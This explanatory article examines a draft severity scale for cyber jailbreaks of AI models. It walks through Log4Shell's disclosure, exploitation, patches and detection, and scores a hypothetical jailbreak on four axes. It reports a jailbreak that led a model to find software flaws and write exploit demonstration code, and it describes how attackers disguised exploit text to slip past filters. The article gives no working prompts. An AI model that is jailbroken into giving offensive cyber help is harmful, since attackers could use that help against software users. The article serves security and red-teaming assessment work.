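# Why the same jailbreak can change severity over time

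## What does a severity score measure, and what can change after it is given?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the safeguards its developer uses to keep it from giving dangerous help. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock, so developers and security researchers have started to rate them by severity. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In one of its worked examples, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model, and the model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of Java software. The jailbreak counts as severe if this happens in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw, but it scores zero if it happens today, even though the model does the same thing both times.

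The baseline, meaning what attackers could already do without the jailbreak, has changed. According to the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand, the draft rates a jailbreak as severe only if it gives attackers something they cannot readily get elsewhere, or makes a harmful task much quicker, cheaper or less demanding of skill. Other scores in use define severity differently, and comparing them requires some vocabulary from both AI and software security.

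### Jailbreaks and software flaws

Anthropic lists several kinds of safeguard for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, limits who gets access to what, and looks through past usage for patterns of misuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore succeed and still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets into this margin, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a wide range of them. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, for one of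 them, to write code showing how an attacker could use it.

Security people call such flaws vulnerabilities. The plainest definition of *vulnerability* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms is an error, flaw or mistake in software that permits or causes unintended behaviour. A recent example is Java4Shell, which Geller (2026) described in *Critical Java vulnerability could help hackers compromise many popular applications* the day after the flaw became public. The flaw is in the part of OpenJDK, an open-source version of Java, that decodes text in the Base64 format. Malformed input can make the decoder overwrite neighbouring memory.

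CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. That effect may be only to show that the flaw exists. The security firm Calif, which found Java4Shell, ran its own code on Atlassian software without logging in.

Calif's announcement on 17 November 2026 was the disclosure, meaning that it made the vulnerability public. The term also applies to jailbreak techniques. CERT/CC points out that a single vulnerability can have more than one disclosure, and that reports differ a lot in content. Some only warn that a product has a problem, while others include working attack code.

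A patch is a software change that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, or that the people who could fix it do not yet know about. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites earlier work by Bilge and Dumitraş, who found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. A flaw can also be public and still have no patch. Among exploited vulnerabilities, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 365 whose first recorded patch came after disclosure, with a median gap of 13.3 days. CERT/CC's guide avoids the term "zero-day" and refers instead to newly discovered vulnerabilities for which no patch exists.

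A scanner is a tool that automatically checks systems for known vulnerabilities. One scanner, Nuclei, uses templates written for particular flaws. Defenders use scanners to find machines that need a patch, but attackers can run them too. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study from November 2026, counts the day someone adds a Nuclei template for a flaw as one possible date for the first public exploit code.

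### The technique, the capability and the flaw

People often say that a jailbreak has become public or harmless without specifying whether they mean the technique, the capability, or the flaw. The technique is the wording or sequence of prompts that gets past the safeguards. The capability is what the model will then do for the user, such as finding memory errors in a large body of code. The flaw is in somebody else's software and exists whether or not any AI model looks for it. One technique can unlock several capabilities, and one capability can be used to find hundreds of flaws.

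A jailbreak technique, the capability it unlocks, and the flaws found with it can each become public on a different date. Suppose a researcher finds a technique in March and reports it privately to the model's developer. In April, a software company discloses and patches a flaw that the jailbroken model had found. In June, another developer releases a model that finds flaws of that kind without a jailbreak. In September, someone posts the original technique on a forum. By the time the technique becomes public, the flaw has been public for five months and the capability has been generally available for three.

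In the Amazon case, too, the technique was new, but Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because the US government had put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the report, and the company had suspended the model for all users. However, it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

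Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, track seven dates for a vulnerability: discovery, report to the vendor, the vendor's acknowledgement, disclosure, first public exploit, first exploitation and patch. They looked for these dates in open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date disclosure for 98.1% of them, the first public exploit for 36.4%, the patch for 15.7% and the report to the vendor for none. An assessor who wants to reconstruct what attackers had available on a given day will therefore often have little more than the disclosure date to work from.

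### Severity, likelihood and risk

For a jailbreak, severity ordinarily means how bad the result would be if somebody used it, and likelihood means how probable that use is. NIST's *risk* entry defines risk as typically a function of the adverse impact of an event and the likelihood that it occurs. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, calculates risk as expected harm, which is the sum of the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. It concludes that risk is not a fixed property of a model on its own, because it can change when the deployment conditions do.

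Marginal risk is the part of the total that one particular thing adds:

marginal risk = risk with the thing − risk without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing how much misuse risk is added by models whose parameters anyone can download, compared with existing technologies. It concludes that the research available at the time was too limited to tell.

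For example, if each garage in a row holds $2,000 worth of tools and bicycles, a burglary costs the owner $2,000, which is its severity. In a normal year, burglars break into one garage in a hundred, so the likelihood is 1% and the total risk is $20 per garage per year. Then somebody discovers that a bent coat hanger opens this make of door, and the likelihood rises to 4%. The total risk is now $80, so the marginal risk of the coat-hanger trick is $60.

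If local shops had for years sold a $5 tool that opens the same door just as easily, and burglars used it, the likelihood of a burglary would already have been 4% before anyone thought of coat hangers. The trick would leave it at 4%, so its marginal risk would be zero. Total risk would still be $80, because a burglary would still cost $2,000. A garage owner who worries about the total risk and an assessor who rates the trick's marginal risk at zero could both be right.

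The subtraction also depends on what the "without" side includes, and sources differ on this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts each attack scenario from the risk that would exist if attackers made no significant use of AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates harm without AI from the additional harm that AI enables. Anthropic compares a jailbroken model with existing tools, including other, weaker AI models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also includes rival models in the comparison, and treats the added risk as minimal if a new model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. When a competitor's model becomes able to find some class of flaws, Anthropic's baseline changes but a baseline without AI does not, so a figure for marginal risk is hard to interpret unless its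 baseline is stated.

Severity scores differ in what they measure. The best-known one in software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and the scores NIST publishes cover only the innate characteristics of a flaw. The *Jailbreak Evaluation* page from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, describes a 0-to-10 scale for jailbreaks. Breadth across vendors and models makes up 40% of that score, and the other 60% comes from how flexible the technique is across subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. The formula does not account for what an attacker could have done without the jailbreak.

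Anthropic's draft severity score starts from the marginal capabilities a jailbreak gives attackers, meaning those they would not otherwise have had. It then adds points for how easily attackers can obtain the technique and turn it into an attack, both of which affect the likelihood of an attack. Despite its name, the score is closer to a rough band of marginal risk than to severity in the sense of the garage example. Much of the puzzle about Log4Shell comes from reading the score as severity in that sense.

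All severity scores are rough. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that scores make comparison easier but can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

### What can change after the score

Sometimes a score changes only because the assessor has learned more. If a vendor announces a vulnerability and gives no details, NIST assumes the worst case and assigns a 10. A lower score later would reflect better information about the same flaw. Records of attacks also need such corrections. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one data collector had logged the publication of exploits as exploitation. Those entries accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

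Those are corrections. Other changes happen in the world after an assessor has scored a jailbreak accurately:

- The baseline changes as new tools, models and information reach attackers, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, makes the related point that today's advanced capability may become commonplace.
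- Knowledge of the technique changes, since a recipe that one researcher keeps confidential this month may be on a public forum the next.
- The safeguards change, as they did after the Amazon report, when Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also flags more harmless coding requests.
- The model behind the safeguards changes when its developer retrains it, connects it to new tools or replaces it with a successor.
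- The number of systems still unpatched changes, because a patch repairs a product such as Windows 10, while each server running Windows 10 stays vulnerable until somebody installs the patch.

Anthropic's safeguards also depend on the baseline. The company wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. Searches that other models or tools can already do fall into a lower-risk category, where the company expects to allow many requests. When a competitor releases a stronger model, a request can move into the lower-risk category even though its wording and the answer Fable 5 would give stay the same. A prompt that gets this answer might then no longer be a jailbreak in any meaningful sense, because the safeguards no longer need to block the answer.

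## What happened to Log4Shell before and after its disclosure?

Anthropic's comparison between December 2021 and today depends on how quickly knowledge of Log4Shell spread and what attackers could still do with the flaw once everybody knew about it. Within three weeks of one engineer's private email about the flaw, attackers were making hundreds of attempts per second to exploit it. They were still trying almost four years later.

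### How the flaw worked

Log4j is a free library of ready-made code that programmers build into Java software to keep a log of what it does. An online shop might use it to record each visitor's browser or each username typed into the login form. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation.

Log4j could also fill in placeholders in the messages it logged. If a message contained a placeholder for the Java version, for example, Log4j looked up the version and wrote it into the log. In July 2013 a user asked for placeholders that worked with JNDI, a Java interface through which programs request data from directory services, including services on other machines. The user supplied the code and the Log4j team accepted it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry. JNDI could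 also fetch Java code and load it into the running program. Log4j processed placeholders in the same way whether the text came from a stranger or from the program's own developers.

An attacker therefore only had to get a short piece of text into a log, for instance by entering it as a username. *The Log4j Incident* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) describes how Log4j then read the text as an instruction, contacted a server the attacker had chosen, downloaded a Java object from it and ran the code inside. The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the other end had to click on anything. A 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference had already described the danger in JNDI, and Log4j gave attackers a new and very easy way to exploit it.

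Attackers could run code even on machines that were not directly reachable from the internet. *Log4shell*, a Clemson University study by Everson, Cheng and Zhang, points out that a website may pass a visitor's text to a database, an overnight batch job or a security monitor. Any of those could run the attacker's code if it logged the text with a vulnerable copy of Log4j.

Nobody knows how many systems had the flaw. Programmers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages, and others had built those packages into their own products, so many organisations did not know they were using it. Hiesgen and colleagues cite a Google estimate that the flaw affected 17,000 packages, or 4% of the total, on Maven Central, a large public store of Java components. The security firm Check Point thought that about 40% of corporate networks could be vulnerable. The Apache Software Foundation keeps no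 list of users, and warned in its December 2021 post *Apache Log4j CVEs* that any figure would be speculation and probably wrong by a wide margin.

The flaw had been in published versions of Log4j for eight years. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught it, although an extensive audit of the code might have. The Board concluded that someone who understood the risks of JNDI could have spotted it in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. This fits Anthropic's premise that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021.

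### From a private email to a public exploit

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, emailed Apache a report of the flaw with a working demonstration. On 29 November Apache began reviewing code for a fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. It added the fix to the source code on 5 December and put out a release candidate, a near-final version for testing, the next day. Apache had not yet issued a security warning, but anyone could read the changes and try to work out what flaw they fixed.

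On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of an exploit on the messaging service WeChat. In the post, BoundaryX analysed the release candidate, so the Board considers it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone connected to it, discovered the flaw in that version. The Board could not confirm this.

The Alibaba engineer told Apache about the WeChat post at 14:06 UTC. Nineteen minutes later, someone tweeted a link to a working exploit (Haynes, 2022, *Log4j Proved Public Disclosure Still Helps Attackers*). Apache moved up its release and published the fixed version, 2.15.0, on 10 December. Some sources date the disclosure to the tweet and others to Apache's announcement the next day.

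Cloudflare and Cisco both recorded attempts to use the exploit before the tweet. Graham-Cumming and Martinho report in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion* that Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, recorded three attempts within 40 minutes on 1 December and no more until 9 December. Cisco reported an attempt on 2 December. A technology company told the Board that the earliest activity was consistent with somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration, so it may not show that attackers already had the flaw. The Board also searched classified material and found no further sign that anyone had used the exploit before 9 December. Careful use against a few targets could have escaped notice, though the record contains no evidence of it.

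### Four patches and a corrected score

Once researchers examined Log4j closely, they found more flaws. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Apache gave each a CVSS score.

| Flaw | Made public (2021) | Fixed in version | Score | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 (Log4Shell) | 9–10 December | 2.15.0 | 10.0 | Run code remotely |
| CVE-2021-45046 | 14 December | 2.16.0 | 3.7, later 9.0 | At first thought: crash the program. Later: run code in some set-ups |
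| CVE-2021-45105 | 18 December | 2.17.0 | 5.9 | Crash the program in some set-ups |
| CVE-2021-44832 | 28 December | 2.17.1 | 6.6 | Run code, if already able to change Log4j's configuration |

The second flaw, CVE-2021-45046, was in the repair. Version 2.15.0 was supposed to stop Log4j from contacting other people's servers by limiting the dangerous lookups to the machine it was running on. The repair was incomplete in certain unusual configurations, but with that limit in place, nobody expected anything worse than a crash. Apache's first description of the flaw mentions only denial of service, which means making a program unavailable. The flaw's score of 3.7 fell in the "low" band of Apache's scale, although Apache labelled it "moderate".

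Researchers then found ways around the limit. Apache raised the score to 9.0, changed the label to "critical" and rewrote the title to mention remote code execution, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*. *Log4j Vulnerability CVE-2021-45046 Now a Critical 9.0* (2021) dates the change to 16 December. In *Apache Revises CVE-2021-45046 Severity, Log4j 2.16.0 Still the Recommended Fix*, a post on a forum run by the security firm Tenable, scaveza gives 17 December and adds that researchers had so far run code this way only on macOS. Apache's page later added three versions of Linux.

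The code in version 2.15.0 did not change between 14 and 17 December. Apache changed the score to 9.0 because it had learned more about what the flaw allowed, and the earlier score had been wrong from the day Apache published it. Unlike the change in Anthropic's example, this one was not caused by the baseline.

### How quickly the attempts came

Cloudflare saw its first attempt after disclosure nine minutes after the tweet, against a gaming website. Graham-Cumming and Martinho report the average number of requests that its filters blocked per minute over the next few days:

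- 10 December: 5,483
- 11 December: 18,606
- 12 December: 27,439
- 13 December: 24,642

Check Point counted 40,000 exploit attempts in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days, according to ITPro's *Log4Shell*. Cloudflare also saw a steep rise. Its 12 December rate works out to nearly 40 million blocked requests that day, almost fifty times Check Point's three-day figure. The two companies watch different networks and may count differently, so neither total represents the whole internet.

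HackerOne runs a platform on which companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, so its data show where those researchers found the vulnerability, not where criminals attacked. HackerOne's *Log4Shell* counts more than 2,000 reports to over 400 customers. Most arrived in the first 14 days, and the number then fell sharply. After review, 75% of the reports kept the maximum severity score of 10.0, while the rest received a lower one because of the system involved. The fall in reports is probably due in part to patching, but researchers may also have run out of easy finds. HackerOne warned against assuming that the threat had gone.

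The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects data from sensors around the internet, saw attempts to exploit Log4Shell almost immediately, many of them from researchers. Activity peaked in the second half of December. The most notable spike came on 28 December, and Ullrich, in *The Rise and Fall of log4shell*, traces it to one coordinated scan from otherwise quiet addresses. Ullrich says attackers and researchers then lost interest.

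Hiesgen and colleagues used network telescopes, which are sets of internet addresses with no services behind them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so the traffic they receive is mostly scanning. The telescopes, in the United States and Europe, recorded the most activity in mid-December. On 19 and 20 December, the American telescope received more than 40,000 packets a day, 80% of them from a single address in Russia. By January, daily traffic had dropped to around 100 events at the European telescopes and 2,000 or fewer at the American one. But scanning returned in waves throughout 2022, which the SANS account of a rise and fall does not include.

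### What these counts cannot show

Many of the early attempts were not attacks. GreyNoise (2022), which tracks internet-wide scanning, attributes a huge part of the first days' surge to security firms, researchers and academics. The internet company Akamai estimated that about 57% of the exploitation activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious actors. The rest came from harmless or unidentified sources.

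It is often impossible to tell from the message alone whether the sender is a researcher checking for the flaw or a criminal exploiting it. The difference lies in the server that the vulnerable machine then contacts, which may only record the contact or may send back malicious code. Hiesgen and colleagues therefore had to leave many sources unclassified. Among those they could classify, the harmless ones appeared only in the first weeks, while the malicious ones continued. The proportion of real attackers can therefore rise even as the total number of sources falls.

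The counts also don't measure how many attacks succeeded. A sensor logs an attempt whether or not it reaches a vulnerable copy of Log4j, and a telescope never has one. Some break-ins did happen. One security company investigated several ransomware cases between January and March 2022 in which criminals had used Log4Shell, and the security firm Sophos saw a wave of attacks on VMware Horizon servers from 19 January. Even so, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted, and in July 2022 it knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure. The Board was tentative about this conclusion because many organisations collected no data on Log4j exploitation and no authoritative source existed.

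### How detection spread, and what it missed

The quickest defence was a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a website. In the first days most attackers copied the same published text, so simple rules matching it worked well. Attackers then began to disguise the text in ways that Log4j would still process. Check Point counted more than 60 variations within three days, and HackerOne found that by 20 December 90% of the attack texts it saw were disguised to get past filters.

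A defender could easily overestimate this kind of protection. Davies (2022) notes in *Log4j* that a vendor could advertise Log4j coverage with a rule that matched only the original text, even though variations would get through. More careful rules also had gaps. GreyNoise looked for the feature common to all the Log4j exploits and reported no false positives, but it found at least two attempts that its rule had missed because the attackers had encoded the text.

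Filters try to stop an attack, whereas scanners and searches try to find the vulnerable software first. Everson and colleagues compare the main ways of doing this in late 2021:

- **Searching the files on a server** for vulnerable copies of Log4j works well where an organisation has full access, and an up-to-date list of software components makes it easier. It is much harder on appliances and smart devices that do not let their owners look inside.
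- **Automated scanners** send test messages and watch for a response. The one from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tried the exploit and 23 variations in more than 60 parts of a web request and seven common form fields. It was good at checking off-the-shelf products, but a system that rejected the unusual requests could look safe when it was not.
- **Penetration tests**, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, can prove that a system is vulnerable. They cannot prove that it is safe, since a different tester might have found a way in.

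The date when "existing tools" could find Log4Shell depends on which tools and which systems are counted. Before the disclosure, there were already tools that tested for the general JNDI problem, including one published by the software security company Veracode. Tools aimed at Log4j followed within days or weeks of the disclosure, but they were far better at finding the flaw in standard products than in custom software or deep inside a network. The Board said ordinary scanning methods also struggled because Log4j was so often buried inside other components.

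Everson and colleagues also tested three stopgaps for systems that could not be patched immediately: a setting that switched the lookups off, removal of the faulty code, and a block on outgoing connections. Their two attacks, one that ran code and one that extracted information, worked on an unprotected system but failed when any one of the stopgaps was in place. They tested only the most basic use of Log4j, though. Apache first recommended the setting but later withdrew the advice, because some programs could still trigger a lookup with the setting on.

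### Still under attack in 2025

The longest record comes from India. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports 704,407 connections carrying Log4Shell attempts, from 5,404 sources, to 209 unused addresses between December 2021 and October 2025. The busiest year was 2023, followed by 2025, so traffic at this telescope was heavier years after the disclosure than in the weeks around it.

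That does not mean more people were attacking. In 2021 and 2022 the attempts came from many countries. In 2023 six addresses in Poland sent about 95% of the year's traffic, and in 2025 24 addresses in Germany sent almost 99%. Over the whole period, addresses in those two countries sent more than four-fifths of the connections. Singh and colleagues also found that about 93% of the messages tried to run commands or download software, which suggests that most of the traffic was hostile. But since so few senders produced most of it, this figure mainly reflects their behavior. Leaving an automated scan running takes very little effort, so heavy traffic at the telescope is also weak evidence about how many victims remain.

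In 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Singh and colleagues cite a December 2023 press report of about 125,000 potentially vulnerable servers.

Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, from a company that tracks open-source components, reports that developers downloaded Log4j from Maven Central nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads, some 40 million, still contained Log4Shell. A later Sonatype report puts the number at 42 million. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* gives the vulnerable share in ten large countries as 8% to 29%, with India the highest. The number of vulnerable downloads differs from the number of exposed machines because an automated system can download the same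 file every time it rebuilds a program, and some of those programs will never log anything from an outsider. If a program does log outside input, an attacker needs no special skill or private knowledge, because working exploits have been public since December 2021.

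## Why would the same Log4Shell jailbreak be critical in 2021 and score zero today?

Anyone can now look up how to exploit Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets an AI model to find the flaw gives an attacker nothing new. In the first days of December 2021, before Apache had released a patch, the same jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into thousands of software products. On Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, any jailbreak that makes no difference to attackers gets the lowest level, however easy it is to use.

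### Who is drafting the scale, and why

Anthropic outlined the scale on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5, and published a fuller draft a few days later. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners helping to write it through Anthropic's Glasswing programme. Anthropic and its partners have modelled the scale on CVSS.

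Anthropic complains that nobody has an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, which makes it hard for developers and governments to discuss one in consistent terms. In the June dispute over Fable 5, for example, the US government thought a jailbreak justified export controls, while Anthropic considered it a borderline case. A shared scale would not have settled that dispute, but it might have clarified what the two sides disagreed about.

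Developers will probably need a severity scale like this for a long time. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. If developers can't eliminate jailbreaks, they have to decide which ones to deal with first.

Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. It has also opened a HackerOne programme where outside researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks they find in Fable 5.

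### The four axes

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The descriptions below combine Anthropic's June outline with its July draft.

| Axis | Question | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or weaker AI models can do the same | The output is as good as a security expert's or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences |
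| Breadth | On how many different offensive tasks does the technique work? | One vulnerability only, which scores 0 | Many targets or many types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to get from the recipe to a running attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the recipe? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps the recipe confidential: both score 0 | A public recipe, or one so easy to find that it might as well be public: full score |

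For capability gain, the existing tools include scanners, public collections of exploits and fuzzers, which feed software malformed input to see whether it breaks. The quality of the model's answers also matters. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 200 suspected flaws, of which one is real, and an expert needs half a day to check each. The attacker then faces up to 100 days of expert work. Anthropic rates the capability gain lower in such cases because the attacker still has to provide the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

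Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps expert hackers or only beginners, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist fifty attempts but produces work that helps an expert hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

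The middle level of discoverability covers techniques that someone could find with standard red-team effort, meaning the ordinary work of people who attack a system to test it (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a reasonable start but argues that they leave out the setting in which a model works. The same jailbreak technique poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in a model with unsupervised access to a company's live systems. This objection is fair from the point of view of the company running the model. The CJS scale mainly measures what a jailbreak gives attackers in general, so a company would still have to work out what it means for its own systems.

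### From four scores to one level

The assessor adds the four scores, and the sum determines one of five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the step from high to critical is much larger than from low to medium. Mitchell reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is critical. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old method of inserting database commands into a website's input, is informational because common tutorials already teach it.

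Two rules modify the addition. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum. An assessor may raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it, and says there may be others:

- A particular output is serious enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.
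- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unresolved findings.

Because scoring stops when a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the Log4Shell jailbreak today apparently never reaches the later step where an assessor could raise its level. That makes sense for a single jailbreak that adds nothing, but it is less obviously right for one that is useless alone and would help an attacker when combined with another. A later version of the scale could usefully address that case.

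### The three Log4Shell cases

In all three of Anthropic's cases, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model into finding Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw then. The third is set today, when the flaw is public and scanners detect it.

The scores below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not Anthropic's. They assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and has equal weight, and that the two December cases differ in whether the technique is public. Anthropic's own pair may differ in some other way.

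| Illustrative case | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2021, confidential technique | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Early December 2021, public technique | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Today, public technique | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | none (CJS-0) |

In early December 2021, the jailbreak deserves the top score for **capability gain** because the flaw let strangers run code on other people's machines, and hardly anyone knew about it besides the Alibaba engineer who had reported it. An attacker could not simply buy or download that knowledge then, but can find it with a search engine today.

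A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, and the cases concern one vulnerability. Real jailbreaks are rarely so limited. A prompt that gets a model to search Log4j for flaws will probably get it to search other libraries too, and the technique would then deserve some points for breadth.

**Ease of weaponization.** This score would depend on how reliably the prompt worked, which the hypothetical doesn't specify. The 3 in the table is for a prompt that usually works within a few tries. Exploiting Log4Shell itself was so easy that it would not have slowed an attacker down much.

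**Discoverability** could have been at either extreme in 2021. A researcher might have spent months on the technique and told only the developer, or someone might have posted it on a forum.

Anthropic concludes that the level changes because the baseline moved, while the model's behaviour was "ultimately the same in each case". The output is the same, but the ability behind it might be quite different. In 2021 a model would have had to work out from the code that Log4j treated strangers' text as instructions. Log4Shell almost certainly appears in a present-day model's training data, so the model may simply recognise the flaw. Finding it would have been good evidence in 2021 that the model could find other unknown flaws of similar difficulty, but it is very weak evidence of that today.

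The zero therefore applies only to finding Log4Shell. If the same technique also gets a current model to find serious flaws that nobody else knows about, the capability gain is above zero and the assessor has to score the other axes. A careful assessor who received a report containing only Log4Shell would try the technique on other software before recording a zero.

A jailbreak that scores zero can still bypass a safeguard. Anthropic puts questions about historical vulnerabilities in its benign category, so a user should not need a jailbreak to ask Fable 5 about Log4Shell. But the company blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Someone who tricked Fable 5 into writing a Log4Shell exploit would bypass that safeguard, even though the exploit has been public for almost five years. Anthropic would still have a reason to fix the bypass, because it wants the safeguard to work.

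### How one flaw could reach the critical level

A breadth score of 0 makes it hard to reach CJS-4 by adding up the axis scores. Mitchell notes that only the highest combined scores fall into the critical band. If each axis runs from 0 to 4, a jailbreak limited to one vulnerability can score at most 12 out of 16. That total would fall short if the critical band started at 13. If the band started at 12, the jailbreak could reach it, but only if the technique was public, worked almost immediately and produced expert-level results.

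An assessor can reach critical much more easily by using discretion to raise the level than by adding up points. The first reason for raising a level is a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, which closely fits Log4Shell in early December 2021. Anthropic adds that this reason can apply even when the technique is narrow or unreliable, so the missing points for breadth don't prevent the raise. In the illustration, the confidential technique scores 7, but an assessor could still raise it to critical because of the one flaw it had found.

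In its commentary on the cases, Anthropic calls the 2021 jailbreak "more severe" but does not use the word "critical". The rules clearly permit a critical rating, but an assessor would most likely need to use discretion to assign it, at least for a confidential technique.

An assessor could not use this reason to raise the level today, even if the zero rule did not apply. Log4Shell still has a critical CVSS score and is still in widely deployed software, but it is no longer new or hard to discover.

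### What "December 2021" leaves out

December 2021 is an awkward date for the example because Log4Shell became public on the 9th. Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find the flaw is reasonable for the start of the month but plainly false by the end. The capability gain would have fallen gradually, within about a week.

On 1 December, a jailbreak that revealed the flaw would have been extremely valuable. By 7 December, an expert could have worked out the flaw from Apache's public fix, but a jailbroken model would still have saved most attackers a lot of time. Anthropic says attackers can sometimes build exploits after seeing a patch, and gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

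By 10 December 2021 a working exploit was circulating on Twitter, so a model that only rediscovered the flaw would have added nothing. But attackers still needed to know which products contained Log4j, and scanners could identify only some of them. A jailbreak that helped an attacker trace the flaw through a company's custom software could still have made the attacker more capable in January 2022, and perhaps even now if the system was unusual.

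Anthropic explains today's score of zero by saying that the vulnerability is "public, well-known, and detected by every scanner". If the jailbreak only finds the flaw in Log4j, the fact that the flaw is public is enough to justify the zero. Scanner coverage matters if the jailbreak locates vulnerable systems, and "every scanner" overstates that coverage. An assessor therefore has to state the task precisely before deciding that existing tools can already do it.

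The same applies to savings of time, money and skill, which the draft also counts. A jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell in Log4j's source code saves nobody any time today. One that carried out a whole break-in, starting with Log4Shell and continuing through the victim's network, might save a beginner weeks. The capability gain would come from everything the model did after exploiting the flaw.

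### Publicity can push the score in both directions

A jailbreak's discoverability score rises to the maximum when the technique becomes public, but its capability gain falls when what it produces becomes public. In the illustration, a confidential technique for finding Log4Shell has a total score of 7 at the start of December 2021. If the technique leaks while the flaw is still secret, the total rises to 11. If the flaw then becomes public, the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

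If the events happen in the opposite order, the score never rises. The disclosure of Log4Shell takes the jailbreak straight from 7 to CJS-0, and a later leak of the technique changes nothing because the assessor no longer scores discoverability. The final level is the same, but only in the first sequence can many people use the technique to obtain something still secret.

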